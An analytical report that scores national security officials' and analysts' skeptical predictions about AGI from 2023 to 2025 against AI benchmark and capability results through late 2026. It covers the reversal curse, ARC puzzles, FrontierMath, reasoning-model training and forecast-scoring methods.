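# How national security skeptics' predictions about AGI compared with AI progress from 2023 to 2026

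## Who the skeptics were and how their claims can be scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that would match or exceed people across nearly all cognitive work. From 2023, a growing number of technologists, and later politicians, held that AGI would arrive within a few years and decide the balance of power between states. National security officials, agencies and analysts questioned these claims. Some doubted that AGI would arrive so soon, or that one invention could settle a contest between great powers. Others made the narrower complaint that the chatbots then on sale were not fit for military work. Few of these skeptics opposed AI as such, and several were working to get more of it into the armed forces.

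### The technology in dispute

Most of the argument was about language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Because a language model produces likely text and does not look facts up unless someone connects it to a source, it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. People in the field call these errors hallucinations.

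Developers have since built two things on top of the basic model. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for good results), to work through a problem at length before it answers. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's command line, and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The most capable models at any given date are called frontier models. The date of a claim matters because a remark about "ChatGPT" in the spring of 2023 was about a chatbot, while the same remark two years later would cover much more.

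AGI is harder to define, and there is no agreed test for it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) combines two standards in one sentence, describing AGI as systems that are as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard years before the second. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, the best-known forecaster of AGI by 2027, used the term for AI that could automate complex knowledge work at or above human level. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, used it for a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, and complained that other people's definitions extended to a new form of superintelligent life. Aschenbrenner and Lindsay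 could therefore both claim to have been right about the same system in 2027. A fair check has to judge each author's prediction by that author's own definition.

### The view that AGI was imminent

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to keep control of AI smarter than people. On June 4, 2024 he released "Situational Awareness", a 165-page manuscript. As retold by Kannegieter, who wrote a rebuttal, it argues that OpenAI's models went from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high schooler's in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Adding as many orders of magnitude of computing power again, along with tools and better ways for models to use their existing abilities, which Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", would produce AI that at least matches a top graduate student. AI that can do AI research would then speed up its own development, leading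 to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, before the end of the decade. Whichever of the United States and China got there first would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Aschenbrenner thought AGI could come as soon as 2027, and he was raising an investment fund based on this thesis.

Five months later, Congress received the idea as official advice. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that reports every year on what trade with China means for American security, and all twelve of its members voted for the 2024 report. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The program would include multiyear contracting authority for the executive branch and a "DX" rating, which marks top priority in defense supply, for the goods that AI developers need. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised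 the chief executive of the software company Palantir, explained the reasoning to Reuters by saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power (Martina and Tong, 2024). The recommendation doesn't include a date for AGI's arrival.

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, presented the view as a story. In the passages Lindsay quotes, defense officials ask whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenseless in cyberspace, and whether AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. In one of the story's two endings, safety regulation leads to a benign superintelligence, and in the other the race continues and humanity dies out.

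These ideas reached Washington. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, which Vandenbroeck reposted as *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, the skeptics Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn cited Senator Richard Blumenthal, who told a hearing in September 2024 that the latest predictions put AGI one to three years away, and Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced a bill that would require the Pentagon to set up an AGI steering committee. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article from Marine Corps University Press, says that strategists and foreign policy specialists until recently could laugh at AI futurists.

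The imminence view combines two predictions, that AGI will arrive soon and that it will give whoever leads in developing it decisive power. Either could be true without the other. AGI might arrive in 2027 but spread so fast that nobody keeps a lead, or it might not arrive until 2045 and then prove decisive. Many of the skeptics disputed only one of these predictions.

### Officials judging the tools in front of them

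Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, spoke at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on June 22, 2023. DefenseScoop (2023), in *Kendall*, reported that he saw "limited utility" for the military in generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) "so far". He cited a lawyer who used ChatGPT for a brief and got cases that did not exist. He was judging an existing product, and he had already asked the service's scientific advisory board for a quick study of military uses and for a permanent group to help bring in AI of all kinds. Breaking Defense's *Kendall* reported that at the same event he called AI more of an incremental advance than people acknowledge, but one with revolutionary potential for the military. By December, he was "pushing hard" to deploy it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*.

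A week before Kendall spoke, Maynard Holliday, the Pentagon's deputy chief technology officer for critical technologies, had ruled out ChatGPT "in its present instantiation". This was a statement of policy, but he also made an optimistic forecast. He told DefenseScoop's reporters and a conference audience that the department would use language models once it could train them on its own data and run them on computers it controlled, and that it would want models that handled imagery and signals as well as words.

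Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, had run machine learning at LinkedIn, Dropbox and Lyft. He worried about AI's reliability. In May 2023 he said that ChatGPT speaks so fluently and with such authority that people believe it even when it is wrong (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon chief AI officer ‘scared to death’ of potential for AI*, 2023). In an Associated Press interview later that year, carried by Newsday, he described all AI as counting the past to predict the future. He also insisted that nobody could say in general whether AI worked, and that one had to pick a use, decide how much error was tolerable, and test. His staff were then studying more than 160 possible uses of generative AI, and he thought first drafts of prose or computer code might be low-risk because a person would review them anyway.

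Martell's other claim was about power. In March 2024, shortly before he left government, he told a House Armed Services panel that it was "fundamentally flawed" to treat AI as a single thing that brings victory to whoever has it, The Washington Times (2024) reported. "Situational Awareness" came out more than two months later. Martell was responding to salesmen's claims, and he said in the same hearing that he remained bullish on AI's ultimate potential.

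Rob Joyce came closer than his colleagues to making forecasts. He had spent 34 years at the National Security Agency (NSA) and was its director of cybersecurity when he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) on April 11, 2023. CSIS's *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA’s Rob Joyce* (2023) records him listing things that ChatGPT would not do for attackers "in the next year" or "in the near term", and predicting that hackers who used AI would outdo those who did not. Later that month, he said he would not be surprised to see a bunch of examples of weaponized AI within the year, according to IAPP's *NSA cybersecurity director* (2023), which cites Wired. The first statement alone could class Joyce as a skeptic, but the other two should be scored as well.

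### An agency with a formal method

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is a separate case because its analysts publish forecasts using a fixed set of probability terms. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on May 7, 2025, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Nearly every judgement in it includes one of these terms, many include a date, and a few are conditional.

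The NCSC was a skeptic only in a limited sense. Most of its judgements warn that AI will make attacks more frequent and more effective. It expressed doubt only about the most extreme outcome, calling fully automated advanced attacks unlikely in the period to 2027. Its analysts also wrote that technical surprise was "likely", which they define as a probability of 55% to 75%.

### Analysts arguing against a date

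Matt O'Shaughnessy was a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with a technical background in machine learning. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023), he argued that claims of imminent superintelligence were speculative and technically disputed. He gave no date or probability, and he granted that nobody can prove or disprove that such a system will exist. He wanted governments to stop diverting scarce attention from privacy, fairness and reliability to superintelligence, and that advice could be sound even if his technical doubts proved wrong.

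On August 2, 2024, the national security law site *Lawfare* published Trent Kannegieter's reply to Aschenbrenner. Kannegieter was chief of staff of a division at Blue River Technology, had held the same post at the machine learning company SparkAI, and was about to start law school. He argued that "AGI by 2027" rests on several leaps of faith about what models can do and what researchers will fix. His unqualified statements about the limits of language models are easier to test than his conclusion, which AGI in 2035 would not contradict. He wrote that none of the obstacles is inherently unsolvable, but that solving them will take new tools and more time, and he treated a ten-year delay as enough to change what governments should do.

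Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who had served in the Pentagon, and Kahn is an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They wrote their article in September 2025, after the release of GPT-5, which they saw as a normal advance. In the text that Vandenbroeck reposted, they judge it "unlikely that superintelligence is actually imminent" and leave open whether AGI will ever come. Most of the article is about policy. They argue that Washington should treat AI as a marathon, use it across government, and not bet on an endpoint that nobody can identify. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) summarized their position as putting practical applications first. Their argument contains a forecast, but the date AGI arrives would not be enough to prove or disprove it, because they also claim that countries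 gain from new technology by adopting it widely.

Jon Lindsay, an associate professor at Georgia Tech who studies cybersecurity and war, was the only one of the analysts to put something like a number on AGI. In November 2025 he wrote that the chances of its appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 were "approximately zero". He argued from his view of what intelligence is, while the others mostly argued from the state of the technology. In his view, computers have no stake in anything, and the judgement that guides military decisions, with its goals and values, remains a human function. If he is right, faster progress on tests should not change his estimate. That makes his claim the boldest in the group and, because he gave years, one of the easiest to check.

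### Rules for scoring

In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, Panter argues that armed forces that expect too much of a new technology grow overconfident and build in weaknesses, while those that expect too little may give a decisive advantage to an opponent who adapts faster. A scoring method that caught only the skeptics' mistakes could not be used to compare these dangers, so the same rules have to apply to skeptics and to those who expected more from AI.

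Kendall's "so far" was a claim about the present, so it should be scored only against what was true in June 2023. When a writer cites a present weakness as the reason something will not come soon, as O'Shaughnessy and Kannegieter both did, the writer is also predicting that the weakness will last. The description can be accurate even if the prediction is wrong, so this report checks separately whether models had the weakness at the time and whether it lasted as long as the argument needed.

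This report judges each claim twice, first as of the date it was made and then as of December 2026. Joyce's claim was about what would happen "in the next year", a period that ended in April 2024, so the behavior of AI systems in 2026 cannot count against it. That behavior does count against anyone who was still repeating the claim in 2026. Some claims have unclear deadlines. "To 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, though neither has arrived as of December 2026, and "near term" and "imminent" set no deadline at all. An unqualified forecast that something will not happen can be proved wrong as soon as it happens, but can be proved right only when the deadline passes.

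A conditional claim can be tested only if its condition was met. The NCSC wrote that there was a realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, *assuming* that defenses lagged or stayed as they were. If defenders had improved quickly, a lack of new vulnerability would not be evidence for or against that judgement. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* similarly require analysts to separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions, and to understand what follows if an assumption proves wrong. The harder it is to tell whether a condition was met, the less it should excuse a failed prediction. Kannegieter wrote that scale alone would not produce AGI in three years "without additional innovation", and since AI researchers innovate all the time, almost any outcome is consistent with that sentence.

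Applying these rules leads to one of five verdicts:

- Held: the claim was true for the period it covered, and events up to December 2026 have not reversed it.
- Held, then overtaken: the claim was true for its stated period and became false later. A description of the tools of 2023 can earn this verdict without anyone having made a mistake.
- Failed: events contradicted the claim within its own period.
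- Open: the date has not come, and nothing has yet settled the matter.
- Not scoreable: the claim has no date, or no threshold that would let two honest people agree on whether it came true.

Predictions by believers in imminent AGI are no easier to score under these rules than the skeptics' predictions. Aschenbrenner's "as soon as 2027" was the earliest date he took seriously, and he gave superintelligence until the end of the decade. The commission's advice defines AGI but gives no date for it. *AI 2027* gives many dates, but it is a scenario, so some details could be wrong even if the underlying forecast is right.

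### Putting a number on "unlikely"

"Held" or "failed" is too crude a score for a forecast that gives a probability. Events that a good forecaster calls unlikely should still happen occasionally, and if they never did, the forecaster should have used a stronger word than "unlikely."

British intelligence analysts have an official scale for such words, the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists its seven ranges, in which "unlikely" means about 25% to 35%. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, uses these terms in its public updates on the war in Ukraine, and the NCSC uses them in all its judgements. Analysts prefer words to figures because most of their judgements are not based on quantitative data, so a figure like 55% would look more exact than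 it is. They separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on how solid the evidence is. The yardstick is partly meant to discourage statements such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", in which an analyst only appears to commit to a judgement.

The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, turns such a forecast into a grade. Write the stated probability as p, and the outcome as o, with o equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for one forecast is

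(p − o)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible. Take "unlikely" as 30%. If the event happens, the score is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. If it does not, the score is (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time, the equivalent of a coin flip, scores 0.25 whatever happens. The same sum for the middle of each range on the yardstick gives the following.

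| Term | Official range | Midpoint | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% | 2.5% | 0.95 | under 0.01 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
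| Almost certain | 95% to under 100% | 97.5% | under 0.01 | 0.95 |

Using the midpoint is a convention, and it affects the score somewhat. If the event happened, an analyst who meant 25% by "unlikely" would score 0.56, and one who meant 35% would score 0.42. Both scores are worse than a coin flip's but much better than the score for "remote chance".

A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose an analyst calls an event "unlikely", meaning a 30% chance, and that is its true chance. The forecast will score 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.21, only 0.04 better than a 50% forecast would get. It therefore takes many such forecasts to tell skill from luck. Average scores can also mislead, because easy questions lower them. Five of the NCSC's six key judgements contain the words "almost certainly", and the first of these is that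 AI will *continue* to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective. A correct forecast of that kind scores near zero but is very little evidence of skill.

Very few of the skeptics gave probabilities that can be scored with the Brier formula. The NCSC did, and Lindsay came close with "approximately zero". If that is read as 1%, he scores 0.0001 for each year in his list that passes without AGI and 0.98 for each year by which it has arrived. Horowitz and Kahn also used the word "unlikely", but they were writing for a magazine and didn't tie the word to a probability scale, so scoring it as 30% would mean inventing a forecast for them.

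### Limits of the record

The claims that survive are the ones somebody thought worth quoting. Coverage of Kendall's June 2023 appearance shows how much depends on the editor. DefenseScoop's headline was that he found tools like ChatGPT currently had limited military utility, while Breaking Defense covered the same remarks under a headline about the Air Force studying "military applications" for ChatGPT-like AI. Both were accurate, but a researcher searching for skeptics would find the first far more easily. Dull, correct assessments in staff papers don't get quoted at all. A count of verdicts on the surviving claims therefore doesn't estimate how often national security officials in general were right.

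Hedging also skews the sample. O'Shaughnessy's "speculative" and Joyce's "near term" can hardly be proven wrong, so the claims that get a clear verdict come disproportionately from people who were willing to be blunt. It would be wrong to treat Kannegieter and Lindsay as the worst forecasters merely because they made claims that could be refuted.

Secrecy also makes the claims harder to score. The NCSC works partly from classified intelligence, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took classified briefings and puts some of what it learns into a classified annex. Outsiders cannot check what either body knew when it wrote. They also cannot see most of what armed forces and intelligence services do with language models, or every attack in which an adversary has used one. One public example is enough to confirm a claim that the military has found a use for these tools, but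 a claim that they have little use can appear true in the public record for some time after it has become false.

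## The claim that language models could not reason and would stop improving

Kannegieter's reply to Aschenbrenner contains the most testable version of this claim. In August 2024 he wrote that language models can't reason, meaning that they can't learn a rule in one setting and apply it in another that their training data doesn't cover. He attributed their apparent reasoning to pattern matching over an immense body of text. Someone who understands multiplication can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, but a program that has only learned correlations should get worse as the numbers get rarer. He cited tests for that kind of drop.

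Any weakness they found also had to last until 2027 to count against the forecast that he was disputing.

### Facts learned in one direction

His simplest test is whether a model can infer "B is A" from "A is B". Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could answer questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but when given the parent and asked for the famous child, it was right 33% of the time. They also trained models on invented facts and then asked for them in reverse. The models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023, and Kannegieter took it as evidence that models had never learned the underlying rule.

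The failure comes from training a model to predict what comes next. A sentence that starts with A and ends with B trains the model to produce B after A, but not A after B. Berglund and colleagues also noted that a model can work out that B is A when "A is B" is in the prompt. The test therefore measures what a model can retrieve from its training, and Kannegieter went too far when he wrote that leading models can't readily work out that B is A.

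The name "reversal curse" can be confusing, because a model that reversed every sentence would also make mistakes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B is often invalid. For example, "Alice's husband is Bob" has to become "Bob's wife is Alice", and "a dog is a mammal" has no valid reversal of this kind.

Ordinary training still produces language models that fail to reverse facts they have learned. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on forward facts alone, and it answered almost none of the reversed questions correctly. With their modified training data, it answered 50% correctly. They also proved that a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the design behind today's language models,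 can learn to reverse facts from data modified this way, so the design itself doesn't rule it out.

Kannegieter had written that neither data augmentation nor a different model size improves the problem. The claim about data augmentation was already out of date. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) lists remedies including one from 2024 that reorders the parts of each training sentence, and another that has a language model write out the reversed examples.

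His deeper point, that models store word sequences while people hold a concept, has held up better. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two training methods that reduce the reversal curse on four benchmarks. Both worked only because they trained the model to predict A as well as B. Inside the models, the researchers found signs of two separate entries, one for each direction, and little evidence of a single fact that the model could read either way.

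There appears to be no published reversal score for the frontier models of 2026. It's also unclear how well such a score would measure reasoning, because models became very good at unfamiliar puzzles while researchers were still trying to fix their failures at reversal.

### Arithmetic and research mathematics

Kannegieter reported that GPT-4 handled one- and two-digit arithmetic but never got above 10% accuracy on numbers with five or more digits. Longer numbers are rarer in training data, but a model that had learned the method should still have got the answer, only more slowly, as a person does.

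Nobody seems to have published the same test on the 2026 frontier models, and the obvious substitutes measure something else. A model that can run code will multiply long numbers correctly, but the computer does the multiplication. A reasoning model can write out the intermediate steps, breaking one long product into many small ones that even GPT-4 could manage. That should help a great deal, though this is an inference rather than a measured result.

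The evidence of models' ability is much better for harder mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) states that its GPT-5.6 Sol model solved longstanding open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory. OpenAI is describing its own product, and proving a theorem is a different task from arithmetic, but solving such problems would be a large advance on failing at five-digit arithmetic.

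FrontierMath offers a more controlled comparison. It consists of original math problems commissioned by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and a program can check the answers. The hardest group, Tier 4, is at research level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) introduced a corrected set of 43, part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026 and went on to solve the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models.

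The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the problems changed, but the errors can't account for most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect solver would still have scored 58%.

### The ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) was the strongest item on Kannegieter's list. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published it in 2019 to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Solving the puzzles requires no language and very little knowledge beyond objects, counting and symmetry. Since each puzzle has its own rule, memorizing old ones should help very little.

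Kannegieter wrote that the best AI score on one benchmark was 43% as of July 2024, while people averaged 84%. AI systems were still failing this benchmark, although Aschenbrenner had written that the field was "literally running out of benchmarks".

In December 2024, less than five months after the article, Chollet announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% on hidden ARC puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had included public ARC puzzles in o3's training, so the format was familiar to the model even if the rules were not. By November 2026, the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had scored 98.5%, according to *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests.

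The foundation had meanwhile released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles of the same kind. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on that year's public contest, gives a top score of 24%. On the November 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6.2 scores 95.8%. Part of the gap exists because contest entrants had to work within a small computing budget and OpenAI did not.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation first tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, and people can solve all of them. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*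 that every frontier system scored below 1% at launch. The best scored 0.50%. This was strong evidence for Kannegieter's view, because the models failed almost completely when they had to discover the rules by acting.

In September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. A harness is the software that sends the state of the game to the model and returns the model's moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the earlier parts of a long session to fit in the model's context window.

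The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none" scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness hid what Sol could do, and claimed that retaining its reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score.

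The Standard figure is the right one for comparing developers. The adapter figure is arguably better for judging whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules, since a person playing the game also remembers what they were thinking a move ago. Either figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't reason about things missing from their training data.

Astra also learned the games quickly. In the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize, which designed the test, had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, but this prediction proved wrong within six months.

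Kannegieter had separately doubted that language models contain a "world model", an internal picture of how things work. When researchers showed that a model placed cities roughly where they belong on a map, he replied that correlation would explain the result, because texts mention nearby cities together. That explanation is harder to apply to the notes Astra wrote in unfamiliar games. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules for how they interacted and multi-step plans, in a shorthand of its own. The notes are a working model of the game, though they aren't conclusive evidence of what goes on inside the network.

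### How reasoning models are trained

These gains came mainly from the reinforcement learning that turns a language model into a reasoning model. In this training, the model writes out its working and then answers problems that a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. The program marks each answer, and training makes the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely.

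DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the details of its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each one earns a reward r, which in the simplest case is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. Each answer then gets a score relative to its group:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the working in the 4 right answers more likely and the working in the other 12 less likely. Nobody has to show the model what good working looks like. During this training, the score of an early version of DeepSeek's model rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics contest.

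Under this formula, the model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 answers are wrong, because every reward then equals the average. The model has to succeed sometimes before it can improve, and its results have to be easy to check.

Models trained this way can also benefit from more computation at the time they answer. The two o3 scores on ARC are one example. Astra's score in the Standard harness also rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. More reasoning doesn't always help, though, since Astra got 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none, higher than its score at low effort. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a related approach, the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution to a puzzle, then repeatedly gets feedback and revises it. Developers built such loops around commercial models and into much smaller systems.

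Kannegieter had come close to describing this mechanism. Aschenbrenner had drawn lessons from AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human Go players. Kannegieter replied, with a point from a talk Aschenbrenner had cited, that most tasks have no reward criterion as clear as winning or losing at Go. That is still true, but mathematics and programming do have clear criteria, and developers started with them. Kannegieter also dismissed chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to work step by step. He argued that the model would still have to pick the right intermediate questions and answer each correctly. Reinforcement learning trains models to do both.

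### Whether this was the "additional innovation"

Kannegieter made an exception to his claim about scale for "additional innovation". A possible example came less than six weeks after his article, on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. He had acknowledged that the labs might be hiding a breakthrough, but he thought this would contradict Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had said that unreleased models were not far ahead of the public ones.

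There is good evidence that scale alone was giving smaller returns. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, which had not been trained to reason at length. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME math problems, while o3-mini, a smaller model with reasoning training, scored 87.3%.

Reasoning training less clearly counts as an innovation from outside Aschenbrenner's forecast. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and researchers had been prompting models to reason step by step since 2022. Aschenbrenner expected gains from letting models think for longer, which he counted under "unhobbling". Kannegieter discussed chain-of-thought prompting and an earlier use of reinforcement learning in the same article, and saw no reason to believe such techniques would overcome the structural problems.

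On a fair reading, reasoning training was the kind of innovation he said was necessary. He was right that more data and bigger models alone would not be enough, but he had considered the main ingredients of the solution and judged that they wouldn't work. His conditional prediction can't be scored, because no leading lab tried to reach AGI by scale alone. His broader judgement, that a 2027 date was too bullish because these problems would take too long to solve, has held up worse for reasoning than for any other problem he listed.

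### The expected shortage of training data

Kannegieter cited analysts whose median estimate was that high-quality public training text would run out in 2028, a date that hasn't come yet. He also expected trouble sooner, from publishers' lawsuits and from the spread of AI-written text on the web, because models would train on their predecessors' mistakes. The lawsuits would cut off data only if courts decided that training on copyrighted work without permission was not fair use.

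The forecast of a text shortage may yet prove correct, but the argument that a shortage would halt progress has weakened. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own attempts at a problem, and a program checks which are good. One mathematics problem can yield thousands of attempts. Developers still need text for the first stage of training, and good problems are scarce too, but developers no longer need new human writing for every gain.

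Kannegieter had anticipated the reply that developers could train models on synthetic data, which computers generate. He asked how developers would know what to generate, or whether it matched the real world, without real-world data for comparison. A program can check a proof or a piece of code, but his question remains a good one for most other knowledge. He quoted a journalist and an AI researcher who were often surprised by how many questions have answers that some expert knows but has never written down. A program can't grade a model on such knowledge until somebody finds a way to express it.

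### The limits that Horowitz and Kahn listed

Horowitz and Kahn made a similar case in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2025, a year after Kannegieter, when reasoning models were already in wide use. In the text that Vandenbroeck reposted, they write that the most advanced language models still have many of the problems they had in 2022. They argue that the models' reasoning is shallow and their generalization brittle, and that the models have no long-term memory, don't keep learning from experience and lack genuine metacognition. They also list hallucinations, which the section on reliability covers.

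Describing the models' reasoning as shallow was defensible at the time, although comparing them with the models of 2022 understated three years of improvement. The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 had been about 5% two months earlier, and the best entry in that year's ARC-AGI-2 contest would score only 24%. Within about fourteen months, top scores on both tests were close to their ceilings.

**Brittle generalization** means that a skill fails when the task changes slightly. Horowitz and Kahn's best evidence for it came six months after they wrote, when every frontier system scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The best models have since closed that gap, but slightly weaker models still clearly show the problem. These scores come from ARC Prize's leaderboard.

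| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | November 10 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (DeepSeek) | October 17 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
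| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 15 | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |

The ARC-AGI-3 column shouldn't be compared with Astra's 62.7% without knowing which harness produced each score. Inkling 2 Small is within two points of the leaders on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but can barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games. Anyone who tested it only on ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark Kannegieter used, would have judged it nearly as capable as GPT-6.2. A buyer who can't afford the top models, or who needs a small one to run on its own computers, still has the problem Horowitz and Kahn described.

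**Long-term memory** is still something that developers build around a model. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use it, so anything it learns about the current task has to fit into the text it can take in at once. In the two Astra results, with the same model and reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% when it had to rely on its own notes and 98.6% when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning. The 36-point gain shows that the workaround is effective and confirms that the model has a memory problem.

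A model capable of **continual learning** would keep improving from experience. Astra learned each game quickly, but what it learned stayed in its notes and the session record. With fixed weights, it would start the next game without that knowledge unless someone supplied the record. No leading developer appears to have shown publicly that a frontier model can keep updating its own weights in use without losing older skills. Research on the reversal curse suggests one reason this is hard. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* notes that existing methods for editing a fact inside a model all suffer from the curse. If an editor changes the name of Alice's husband to Bob, the model may still not know who Bob's wife is.

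The article's claim about **genuine metacognition**, or awareness of one's own thinking, can't be scored as written. A model can check its work and change its plan, but the article doesn't explain what would make that genuine metacognition.

### GPT-5 as a normal advance

Horowitz and Kahn called GPT-5 a normal advance in response to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had compared his company's work to the Manhattan Project. In the same article, they wrote that AI systems continue to improve, and they did not say that progress would stop.

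The Epoch Capabilities Index is a good way to check this because it combines many benchmarks on one scale. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as the result of the model's ability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope a, which says how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch fits all of these values together from the available results, so a moderate score on a hard test earns a model much more credit than a high score on an easy one. The points have no meaning outside the scale, but they should show a jump in the rate of progress if one occurred. Epoch published the values below in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and, for Astra, in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The last column is simple arithmetic.

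| Model | Released | Index | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | about 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | about 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about 16 |

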